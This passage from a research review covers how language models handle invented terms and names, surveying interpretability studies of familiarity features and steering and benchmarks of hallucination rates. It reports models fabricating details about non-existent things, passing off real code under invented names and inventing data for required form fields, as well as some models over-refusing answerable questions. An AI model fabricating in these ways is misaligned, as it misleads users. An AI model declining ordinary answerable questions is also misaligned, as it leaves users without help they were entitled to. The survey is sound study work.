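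Speed was not greatly concerned that the study's tests had appeared in the models' training data, partly because many of the tests are hard to find. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did no better on a set of puzzles they reported having seen before. But a model's report about its own training data is weak evidence, and newly generated items would avoid the problem. Even a perfect score on new items would not rule out fabrication, since Jung and Gonen found that models often acknowledge that a term does not exist and still supply details when a question presupposes that it does.

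No published experiment appears to have compared morphologically structured nonwords with unstructured ones in a large chat model, as psychologists did with "woodness" and "woodnels". The nearest evidence is indirect. Kaplan and colleagues' probe wrongly classified "quadruropic" as a word, while GPT-J gave rare words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities than other rare words. Psychologists have published large sets of both kinds of nonword along with people's responses, so researchers could test this directly by asking a model the same question about each string and checking whether it accepts the ones that people find hard to reject.

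## Internal signals of familiarity and the decision to answer

A vocabulary test records only a model's answers, but the model's internal activity may contain information that those answers don't show. Kim and Lee found that a model can use information about a word's first sound without reporting it when asked. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for familiarity signals, which are patterns of activity that differ between things a model knows and things it doesn't. Most of this work uses the names of people, places, films and songs, and little of it uses coined common nouns such as "convulorrhea".

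### Features and steering

Several of these studies use Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that represents each token as a vector of 2,304 numbers at every layer. A single number rarely stands for anything recognisable, because the model mixes many properties into the same numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites such a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

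x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the model's vector, b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction from the dictionary, and each a is the strength of that direction. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately and penalises it for using many directions at once, so for any token almost all the strengths are zero. Researchers call these directions features, and a feature is active when its strength is above zero. Training determines the features, and researchers then label each one, for example as "unknown name", by looking at the texts that activate it, so the label is an interpretation.

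A feature that is active on unknown names might still have no influence on what the model writes. Researchers test this by steering. While the model is running, they add a multiple of the feature's direction d to the vector x, giving x + αd, and check whether the reply changes. The number α sets the strength of the steering.

### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Gemma 2. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete sentences stating facts about them, such as who directed a film. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers discarded the names in between. "Unknown" therefore means unknown to the model, and most of the unknown names belonged to real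 but obscure things.

The researchers then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name, where detokenization has combined the pieces. They gave each feature two separation scores. The score for unknown names is the share of unknown names that activate the feature minus the share of known names that do. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. The score for known names reverses the subtraction.

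The best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. To find signals that were not specific to films or cities, Ferrando and colleagues ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of name. They chose one feature for known names and one for unknown names, both from the middle layers.

The "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up variant of the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Each fake is well formed and very close to a famous name, so a model can register a name as unfamiliar despite both properties. But these are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the feature is active on such fakes. It also shows the features' activity on sentences about made-up things such as "Quixium alloy" and "the Glibberthorn plant", again without a rate.

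In a test on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs, the "unknown" feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in the larger Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The "known" feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%. The "unknown" feature was therefore active more often than the "known" feature in all three models, as it should be for new songs, but it missed between a quarter and almost half of them. Some of the titles may still have appeared in the training text.

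For the steering tests, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions, 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature brought refusals close to 100%. When they edited the model's weights so that no part of the network could write along that feature's direction, refusals dropped sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and strengthening the "known" feature in Llama did not reduce refusals.

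The features seem to affect whether the model retrieves facts. Some parts of the attention mechanism, called heads, normally carry facts from the end of a name to the point where the answer begins, and they attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names.

The researchers also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although its internal activity differed between known and unknown names.

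### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a venue for research on the inner workings of its models, gives a more detailed account, focusing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from 2024. Given an unfinished sentence about the sport played by "Michael Batkin", outside a chat format, the model completed it with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he played, the model apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of him.

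The researchers traced this reply with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features strengthen or weaken one another for one prompt. They found a group of "can't answer" features that receive input from features active in any human-assistant conversation, so declining seems to be the model's default. "Unknown name" features also promote declining, and they too appear to switch on for any name unless something suppresses them.

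When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate more general features for known entities and known answers. The general features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". On this account, a model declines unless the general features activate, so it doesn't need to detect that a name is new. It fabricates when the general features activate wrongly.

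Anthropic's researchers tested the account by changing the features' strengths. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical". Other results fit the account less well. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the researchers had to push features far beyond their usual strength to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

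They also studied a fabrication that arose without steering. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. The "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too. Apparently, the model recognised his name but did not know any of his papers, and recognising the name was enough for it to answer.

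A model can also treat an entity as familiar but get facts about it wrong. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that extends the English experiments to Arabic, reports that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. The steering method still worked on this false association.

The Anthropic account is based on a few prompts given to one model, and the researchers say they chose cases where their method worked. The prompts were all about people's names, so a strange common noun may not activate anything like the "unknown name" features.

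### Famous, obscure and invented names

A feature that separates famous names from unknown ones could be responding to odd spelling rather than a lack of knowledge. To address this, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared three kinds of name in four versions of Bielik, a Polish model. Each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians) had 42 famous names, 42 names of real but obscure people or places, and 42 invented names that followed Polish word structure. "Roman Lewandowicz", which recalls the footballer Robert Lewandowski, is in the style of the invented names.

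Brzezinka used two methods, neither of which involved a sparse autoencoder. One was a probe. The other needed no training and measured how widely activity was spread over the neurons in one layer. One such measure is the sum of all the pᵢ², where pᵢ is neuron i's share of the layer's total squared activity. The sum is 1 when only one neuron is active and 0.1 when ten are equally active. A related entropy measure captures the same property. Brzezinka took all the measurements at the last token of the question, a few tokens after the name, where the spelling of the name should matter less directly.

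The table gives the results for athletes as AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The ranges cover the four models, and the last column shows how well a name's token count alone separates the groups.

| Groups compared | Spread of activity | Probe | Token count alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.61–0.68 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.69 |
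| Obscure and invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.52–0.64 |

The comparison between famous and obscure names is the most informative because both groups are real and have natural spellings. The models separated these two groups as well as they separated famous names from invented ones, so strange spelling cannot be the main cause. This result also means that the signal tracks how familiar a name is, not whether its bearer exists. A rare but real medical term could therefore produce much the same signal as "convulorrhea".

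Obscure and invented names still differed somewhat, and Brzezinka treats this difference as an upper limit on the effect of spelling and plausibility. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the spread measure is the best result from many layers, and the same procedure with randomly shuffled labels reached about 0.70 in one run out of twenty. The real result for the smallest Bielik was no higher. The scores also ignore direction, so they do not show whether the invented names looked more familiar or less familiar than the obscure ones.

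Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026) found an equally clear signal in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model 50 questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real things. A probe separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards. One attention head also separated common real things from obscure ones, with an AUROC of 0.993.

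Some of this separation requires no knowledge of the world. The length of the name token's vector before the first layer classified 83% of the questions correctly. That vector is the same wherever the token appears, so it can reflect only the token itself, for instance how rare it is. A person would also recognise all the invented names in this test as fake, so perfect detection of names like "Norlandia" does not guarantee detection of a convincing technical term.

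### From the signal to the answer

A model can contain a clear familiarity signal and still fabricate. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes from the Bielik models, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people. The models refused only twice and hedged once. Brzezinka asked for one-sentence answers, which may have made the models less likely to decline. But under the same prompt, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones, compared with 7 of the 42 famous ones. Whether the signal affects the answer depends on the model, and Brzezinka attributes the difference to how the developers tuned the models.

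Later experiments also cast doubt on how much the features found by Ferrando and colleagues control refusals in ordinary use. The original steering added a vector about twice as long as the one it changed. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated this steering in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and again found a strong effect: abstention on 400 questions about unknown names rose from 33% to 79%. They then set the "unknown" feature to a value near the top of its natural range, at the name's last token only. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A value far outside that range, at the same token, raised abstention by 12 points.

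Che and Li also paired questions about known names with similar questions about unknown names and swapped the value of one signal between them. Copying the unknown name's value into the known name's question tests whether the signal is enough to produce abstention, and copying the other way tests whether abstention depends on it. The table gives each effect as a share of the natural difference in abstention between known and unknown names. The "whole direction" is the difference between the average vectors for known and unknown names, computed without a sparse autoencoder.

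| Signal | Made to look unknown: abstention gained | Made to look known: abstention lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "unknown" feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, "known" feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, whole direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama, whole direction | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for single features is clearly different from zero. The whole directions had larger effects, but with opposite patterns in the two models. In Llama, giving a known name the value of an unknown one produced almost the usual rate of abstention, while the reverse change had little effect. Other parts of the network may hold the same information and compensate for the change.

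The small effects are compatible with the sharp drop in refusals that Ferrando and colleagues got by editing the weights, because that edit blocked the direction at every layer and token, whereas Che and Li changed one token at one layer. When they tested a separate direction that controls whether a model refuses an instruction, changing it at one place lowered refusals by 6 points and removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. But their results undermine the idea that small natural changes in a single feature decide whether the model answers. They also cite a 2026 replication by Vicentino in Qwen, a Chinese model, in which steering one feature did not improve calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) and removing several features increased hallucination.

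Galeone and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing directions. They measured the cosine between the direction that detects invented names and a direction that produces refusals, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. Steering along one detection direction lowered fabrication from about 70% to 40%, but steering along a direction computed from the average activity for real and invented names made fabrication more common. The refusal direction works better, unsurprisingly, because the researchers built it from the output weights of words such as "No" and "cannot". Steering along it makes those words more likely whether or not the model has detected anything unfamiliar.

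Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% on questions about plausible inventions such as "the Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly declined only about 2% of questions about real things. The signal that an item is unfamiliar may therefore be present before anything connects it to a refusal.

### Invented words and judgements about real facts

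The studies above test whether a model recognises a name. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) examines how unfamiliar words affect a model's judgements about ordinary facts. The researchers tested 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings.

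Some of the statements came from fiction, such as one calling a snozzberry a type of berry. Others used synthetic words for both nouns, such as "Dostab is a scencer". The researchers generated one set of synthetic words to match the letter pairs of ordinary statements and another to match those of the fictional ones. This makes the synthetic statements about as well-formed as the statements they were matched to, but only in their letter pairs.

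The researchers first recorded which true statements a model accepted. They then put 100 fictional or synthetic statements at the start of the prompt and asked again. The retraction rate is the share of the accepted true statements that the model no longer accepted. The table gives the median rate across the models.

| Statements at the start of the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
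| Synthetic, letter pairs of ordinary statements | 51% | 49% |
| Synthetic, letter pairs of fiction | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, true within the story | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar inventions disturbed the models' judgements more than familiar ones, though the differences were less consistent for medical treatments. When the researchers instead retrained a probe with the extra statements labelled as true, retraction rates stayed below 8%, so most of the effect appeared in the models' answers rather than in this internal measure.

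The models also gave the synthetic words lower probabilities than the fictional ones, so letter patterns copied from real text did not make the words familiar. But those patterns were letter pairs, which are much smaller than morphemes, and "Dostab" contains nothing like "-rrhea". Dies and colleagues also never asked the models for facts about the invented words. A model that stops accepting a true statement after a hundred lines of nonsense may be confused, or may reasonably infer that the conversation is no longer about the real world. The experiment is therefore some evidence that models react differently to familiar and unfamiliar inventions, but it provides no evidence about fabrication.

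### Could familiar parts look like familiarity?

The features and circuits above suggest the hypothesis that recognisable morphemes in a coined word may partly activate the signal for known things. "Convulorrhea" would activate some of the same features as "convulsion" and "rhinorrhea". These would weakly activate the features for known entities or known answers, which would suppress the tendency to decline. The model would then supply the facts that usually follow a medical term. A string with no recognisable parts would activate none of these features, so the model would decline by default.

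The hypothesis requires that familiar parts raise the signal and that a small rise in the signal makes the model more likely to answer.

The evidence that familiar parts trigger the familiarity signal is mixed. Kaplan and colleagues' probe classified "quadruropic" as a word, and ChatGPT's inflection errors show that an invented word can lead a model to a similar real one. The "known" feature was active on up to 22% of the new song titles, many of which presumably consist of ordinary words. However, "Turquoise Submarine" activated the "unknown" feature even though it contains only familiar words, and the Bielik models separated famous names from well-formed invented ones almost perfectly. GPT-J's lower probabilities for rare words with recognisable parts also count against the hypothesis.

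Findings about names may not carry over to coined terms, however. A model can infer little from recognising "Roman" in "Roman Lewandowicz", because the meaning of a name does not follow from its parts. Technical terms are often built from meaningful parts, so a model is usually right to treat "-rrhea" as evidence about an unfamiliar disease. The features for a medical topic might therefore respond more strongly to a coined term than the features for a famous athlete do to a similar name.

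The Karpathy case supports the link from the signal to the answer, since even weak activation of the "known answer" features accompanied a fabrication, and suppressing them stopped it. Che and Li's swaps test this link more systematically. They make an unknown name look known, which is an extreme version of what familiar morphemes might do. The swaps removed 61% of the natural difference in abstention in Gemma (about 17 percentage points), but only 7% in Llama (about 3 points). A partial rise in the signal would probably have less effect than a complete swap, so even if the hypothesis is correct, the effect of familiar morphemes on fabrication could be moderate in one model and negligible in another.

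Familiar morphemes can hardly increase fabrication in a model that almost never declines to answer. Bielik, for example, described invented athletes although its internal signal marked them as unfamiliar. Any such effect should be easiest to find in models that decline about half the time.

### Separating "known" from "merely parseable"

Nobody seems to have recorded these signals while varying only the morphemes of a coined word. Such an experiment would have to distinguish a model that has learned a word from one that can only break it into meaningful parts. Known words also differ from coined words in several other ways that could produce the same signal.

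Token count is one possible confound. In Brzezinka's sets of writers and musicians, where token count predicted fame no better than guessing, the models still separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher. Tests of coined words would also need to match token counts. For example, a researcher could compare the invented "convulorrhea" with "galactorrhea", a real but uncommon term for abnormal milk flow, after checking that the tokenizer splits both into the same number of pieces.

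String probability is harder to control for. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether their features track how predictable a token is, and found correlations between −0.001 and 0.07 in a large body of web text. That makes a general link unlikely. But in Gemma 2 2B the features were active on only about one token in 200, so a link confined to unusual names could almost disappear in an average over all tokens. Comparing names or words of equal probability would be a better test.

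If a model has learned the word "galactorrhea", it will give the word's last pieces a high probability as a result, so matching words on the model's own probabilities could remove the difference the experiment is meant to find. Researchers could instead estimate how typical a string is from a list that counts every word once, as Ku and Pierrehumbert did.

A separate comparison is needed to test whether resemblance to a real word raises the signal for known things. "Rhinurrhea", a misspelling of "rhinorrhea", is close to one real disease, while "convulorrhea" shares parts with several words but matches none so closely. If the signal rises only for the misspelling, the model is probably processing it as the word it resembles. If the signal rises for both, the familiar suffix may be enough to raise it.

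The researcher could also put the same parts in an order that English does not allow, as in "rrheaconvulo", which keeps most of the familiar material but is no longer well formed. If the signal stayed just as high, it would be responding to the familiar pieces. If it fell, it would be responding to how they fit together. The tokenizer may split the reordered string differently, so the researcher would need to check the token counts again.

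Brzezinka's comparison of famous, obscure and invented names provides a further check. It would be surprising if a coined term activated the signal more than an equally parseable real term that the model has also never learned. If both terms produce the same signal, and it is stronger than the signal from an unstructured string, the signal at least partly reflects parseability. The experiment would also have to record the model's replies, because the signal may change without changing the answer.

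## How often models describe things that do not exist

Several research groups have counted how often models' replies describe invented things as if they were real, and their figures range from under 1% to over 95%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, and much of the rest comes from how the researchers worded their questions and scored the replies.

### Building 62,411 inventions

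The largest collection is PhantomBench, the source of "convulorrhea". Jung and Gonen built its 36,901 terms and 25,510 names from lists of real ones. The terms come from medicine, science and law, and most of the names are for events such as festivals, elections and natural disasters.

Jung and Gonen's program invents a term by taking a real one and replacing half of its words, either with other words from the same list or with blends of two of them. "Nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry", in which the first word joins the front of "enteric" to the back of "macromolecule". Many of the results contain no coined word. "Levamisole dermatitis", for example, is a new combination of a real drug and a real skin complaint. But the examples they give from one small set of 302 medical terms, "Airsicol", "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea", are all single coined words.

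The program creates names by combining a common sequence of words with a rarer one. For example, many conference titles begin with "Methods in", so adding "Intelligent Human" produces the name of a conference that never took place.

The program made 109,573 candidates this way and searched for each one, in four styles of capitalisation, in a public collection of text containing 2.6 trillion tokens. It discarded the 31,001 candidates (28%) that had even one exact match. More than a sixth of these had over 1,000 matches, so recombining real terms often produces another real term. Jung and Gonen then removed some of the names that shared a frame, which left 62,411 items.

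Some real terms still got through. A web search flagged 4.6% of a sample of 2,260 items as existing, and 6.9% had a similar variant in the text collection. Removing either group hardly changed the results.

It is less certain that the invented terms look as well formed as real ones. Two fluent English speakers rated how well formed 50 invented terms and 10 rare real ones seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The invented terms averaged 3.89 and the real ones 3.50, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the two raters agreed barely more than chance would predict, so these averages are weak evidence.

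### What the rate counts

Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate as the share of replies in which the model does not abstain:

hallucination rate = (number of replies that do not abstain) ÷ (number of all replies)

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies each reply as abstaining or not. On a sample of 120 replies, its labels agreed with those of four human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another.

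The definition of abstention is generous. It covers admissions of ignorance and guesses marked as guesses, but also requests for more context and suggestions that the user meant something else.

A reply can therefore count as an abstention and still mislead. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Of those 23, 11 contained false or invented information. When asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B said that the event was not widely known, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport and gave an exact date.

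In other cases the scoring is strict. Even the obvious reading of "levamisole dermatitis" counts as a hallucination if the model gives it without a caveat.

### One term, two questions

Jung and Gonen put several questions to the models about each invention. Two of them look like this when filled in with the same word:

- Does the term "convulorrhea" actually exist?
- Where was "convulorrhea" discovered?

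The first question leaves both answers open, but the second presupposes that convulorrhea exists and that somebody discovered it. A model that answers "in France" or "not in France" accepts those assumptions, and it can reject them only by objecting to the question.

Six popular open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, hallucinated in an average of 16.2% of replies when asked whether a thing existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant. Averaging the published figures the same way gives 22.0% for questions about dates and 28.7% for questions about places. Gemma 3 12B raises all these averages substantially. Without it, the rate for meaning would be 22.8%, still about twice the 10.2% for existence.

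The table shows hallucination rates for a smaller set of 1,060 terms, without the names.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.5% | 54.6% | 32.1% | 43.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
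| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the test, accepted only 6.3% of the terms as real when asked directly, but explained the meaning of 41.6%. For at least 35% of the terms, it gave a meaning but did not accept the term as real when asked, so a belief that those terms exist can't fully explain its failure on them.

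Presupposition explains only part of the difference. "When did it originate?" presupposes at least as much as "What does it mean?", yet most models did better on dates. Jung and Gonen suggest that dates and places are narrower kinds of answer than meanings, which can be almost anything. Models also hallucinated more when asked about a term's etymology, uses or relation to other terms than when asked for a date or place. Some of the 41.6% must be unmarked readings of the "levamisole dermatitis" kind, though nobody has counted them.

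The date column is therefore a better measure of fabrication in the narrow sense. It is lenient, because a model passes if its answer is that the term emerged gradually and has no particular date.

The direct question may also push a model toward answering no, because people seldom ask whether a term "actually" exists unless they doubt it. The gap between 16.2% and 33.4% could therefore reflect this hint of doubt as well as the presupposition in the other question.

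Newer models did not improve on every kind of question. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, the fabrication rate fell from 37.8% to 14.3% for dates of invented names but rose from 33.2% to 41.6% for meanings of invented terms.

### Other inventions, other rates

Most of these terms combine several words, and the overall rates probably overstate how often models hallucinate about a single coined word. In the set that includes "convulorrhea", the six open models hallucinated about meaning in 22% of replies on average. The averages for the other four sources of terms were between 36% and 47%, and all six models had their lowest rate on the "convulorrhea" set. That set is also by far the smallest and has its own subject matter, so the lower rate may not be due to its terms being single words.

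Models did much worse on an older test, largely because it was stricter. For *HypoTermQA*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) had GPT-3.5 make up terms from common words, such as "turbo-jump dribble" for basketball. They dropped any that turned up in a web search and kept 784. Each test question paired an invented term with a similar real one, such as "alley-oop". To pass, a model had to describe the real term correctly without accepting the invented one.

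No model passed more than 11.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 passed 5.7% of the time. Not every failure was a fabrication, because a model also failed if it denied that the real term existed, gave it the wrong meaning or left either term out. The format was also harder than a plain question, because asking how a turbo-jump dribble relates to an alley-oop presents both as familiar basketball terms. These scores can't be compared with those from PhantomBench, and the models are several generations old.

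*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from 2024 on two kinds of invented things. The first kind had names made by mixing words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as "Penapis lusitanica". The second kind were businesses, events and products that language models made up, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. The score was the false acceptance rate, the share of replies in which the model wrote as if the thing existed.

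The researchers also asked the same models questions with answers on Wikipedia, to see how often the models declined to answer when they should have been able to. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Declined answerable questions | Accepted recombined names | Accepted names made up by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 19.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 40.7% | 7.3% |
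| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 90.9% | 76.1% |

All 13 models accepted the recombined names more often than the other set, with average rates of 58% and 24%. One possible reason is that the recombined names are made of real parts. Another is that training data contains little or nothing about most species of beetle or moss, so a model's lack of information about a name doesn't suggest that the name is invented. The two sets differ in subject and in how the researchers made them, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

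A reply about a recombined species name can mix sound inference with invention. A Claude model said "Koponeniella brandegeei" belongs to the genus Koponeniella, which follows from the way biologists name species. It also said the plant is native to Mexico, which no naming rule implies.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Jung and Gonen found that hallucination rates in the Qwen 3 family generally fell as model size increased, but only up to a point. When they asked where an invented event or other named thing was located, the rate fell from 33% for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to 16% for the one with 14 billion. It then rose to 43% for the largest, with 32 billion.

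Jung and Gonen found a similar rise in Llama, where the rate for meanings of terms was 26% at 8 billion parameters and 51% at 70 billion. But the small model was version 3.1 and the large one version 3.3. In Bang and colleagues' results, the 70-billion-parameter model accepted 41% of recombined names in version 3.1 and 67% in version 3.3. Much of the increase that Jung and Gonen attribute to size may therefore come from changes in training.

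Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did badly. GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek-R1 32B rarely said that invented terms existed, but they described more than half of them when asked for a meaning. When GPT-OSS was set to reason for longer, the share it described fell from 55% to 41%. This may not be a real improvement, because the model often ran out of space before it reached an answer at the longer setting, and the published rates exclude those cases. On questions about where a term came from, it finished only a quarter of its replies.

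Jung and Gonen did not compare the same model before and after it was trained to reason. AbstentionBench, a collection of questions without a proper answer, comes closer to that comparison. *Padding to k* (2026), a study of how models fill lists, cites AbstentionBench's finding that training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average.

Specialist training reduced hallucination in one of three cases. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3 4B, hallucinated about invented medical terms 47% of the time, against 90% for the general model. BioMistral hallucinated more often than the model it was built from, at 76% against 67%. The legal model SaulLM hallucinated about invented legal terms 90% of the time, against 64% for its general counterpart. Training on many legal documents presumably teaches a model to write fluently about legal terms, including ones that were not in those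 documents.

### Invented or merely rare

A user who asks about a strange medical term is more likely to have found a rare real one than an invented one. Jung and Gonen therefore asked the models the same questions about real terms and names. They called one common if it had at least 500 matches in their text collection and rare if it had at most 15.

Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of item, abstention rates for invented things correlated strongly with those for rare real things (0.777) and much less with those for common ones (0.306). Correlated rates tend to rise and fall together, but they may still differ in size.

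The models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare things. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting ignorance and guessing from the parts. For the typical model, 9% of the abstentions about invented things would have to change type to match the mix for rare things, and 43% to match the mix for common things. With common things, models more often accepted that the thing was real and declined only to give the particular fact.

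This fits Brzezinka's finding that a model's internal signal tracks how familiar a name is, not whether the thing it names exists. If a model has no record of a term, the honest reply is that it doesn't know the term, whether it is rare or invented.

A model may fabricate rarely because it tends to decline questions in general. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most often on PhantomBench's inventions, and all three also tended to decline more questions about common real things. In Bang and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 8B accepted few invented names but declined 83% of the questions about Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o declined hardly any of those questions but accepted two thirds of the recombined names. Some refusals were no doubt justified, since a small model fails to retain much of its training text, but a model that declines nearly every question is of little use even if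 it rarely fabricates.

The trade-off varies between models. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B both declined 57% of answerable questions, but Claude accepted 60% of the recombined names and Llama accepted 11%.

### An invented detail in passing

In all the tests described so far, researchers asked models about the invention itself. In practice, an unfamiliar term often appears within a longer request about something else. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, using clinical cases that each contained one made-up detail.

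HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples of invented medical terms, a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers wrote 300 queries containing inventions like these for six chatbots, which repeated or elaborated on the invention in 50% to 82% of cases. A short warning in the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%. The overall range combines coined words, such as "neurostatin" with its drug-like ending, and phrases made of ordinary words, such as "cardiac spiral sign".

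Doctors' notes seldom contain deliberate inventions, so the review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* lists testing with invented terms as a design that does not mimic real-world use. But real notes do contain misheard drug names and garbled abbreviations, and a model that accepts "serum neurostatin" might accept those too.

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, on 100 questions about orthodontics. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a non-existent brace system named among real ones. Hallucinations appeared in 89.8% of all answers, but most were citations that the researchers could not verify. They classified only 13% of the answers as containing an error that could change a patient's treatment.

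The researchers coded 98 answers as describing a non-existent appliance or device at length without any hedge. Only the 225 answers to questions with an invented element could receive that code, so the rate for those was roughly 44% or higher.

Programmers meet the same problem when they ask for code that uses a nonexistent library or method. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models and found that 18% of the hallucinations about plausible but nonexistent things consisted of ordinary, real code with the invented name attached. In this form of silent substitution, the model keeps the user's name for the thing but takes the content from something else. The code may well run, in which case no error message warns the user.

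In the same test, models sometimes included some warning with a hallucination. The three models with the lowest hallucination rates did so in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models.

### Forms that leave no room for "unknown"

Much of the output of language models goes to other programs, which expect a fixed format with named fields. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what happens when the format has no place for the honest answer. The experiment used no coined words. The things it asked about existed, but the evidence was missing.

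In the main test, 13 models read a social media post with counts of its likes and replies, but without the text of any reply, and had to say what people thought of the post. They answered in ordinary prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required an opinion, a list of themes and a sample quotation. The table shows how often five of the models invented a reaction.

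| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost always said in prose that the replies were missing, so it could tell they were, but it invented a reaction in all 40 trials when it had to fill in the required fields. Haiku avoided this by breaking the format and explaining in prose why it could not fill in the form, which is honest but would crash a program waiting for data.

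A second test, with records of support calls that nobody had transcribed, shows which fields lead the model to invent answers. GPT-5.5 always filled in the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation from the customer, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that no quotation was available.

Usman worked alone and ran about 40 trials for most of the figures in the table. The scoring is also open to dispute, because some of the answers were arguably guesses from evidence, and the form did not let the models mark them as guesses. For example, thousands of likes are some evidence that people approve of a post, and a customer who has called three times before may well be frustrated.

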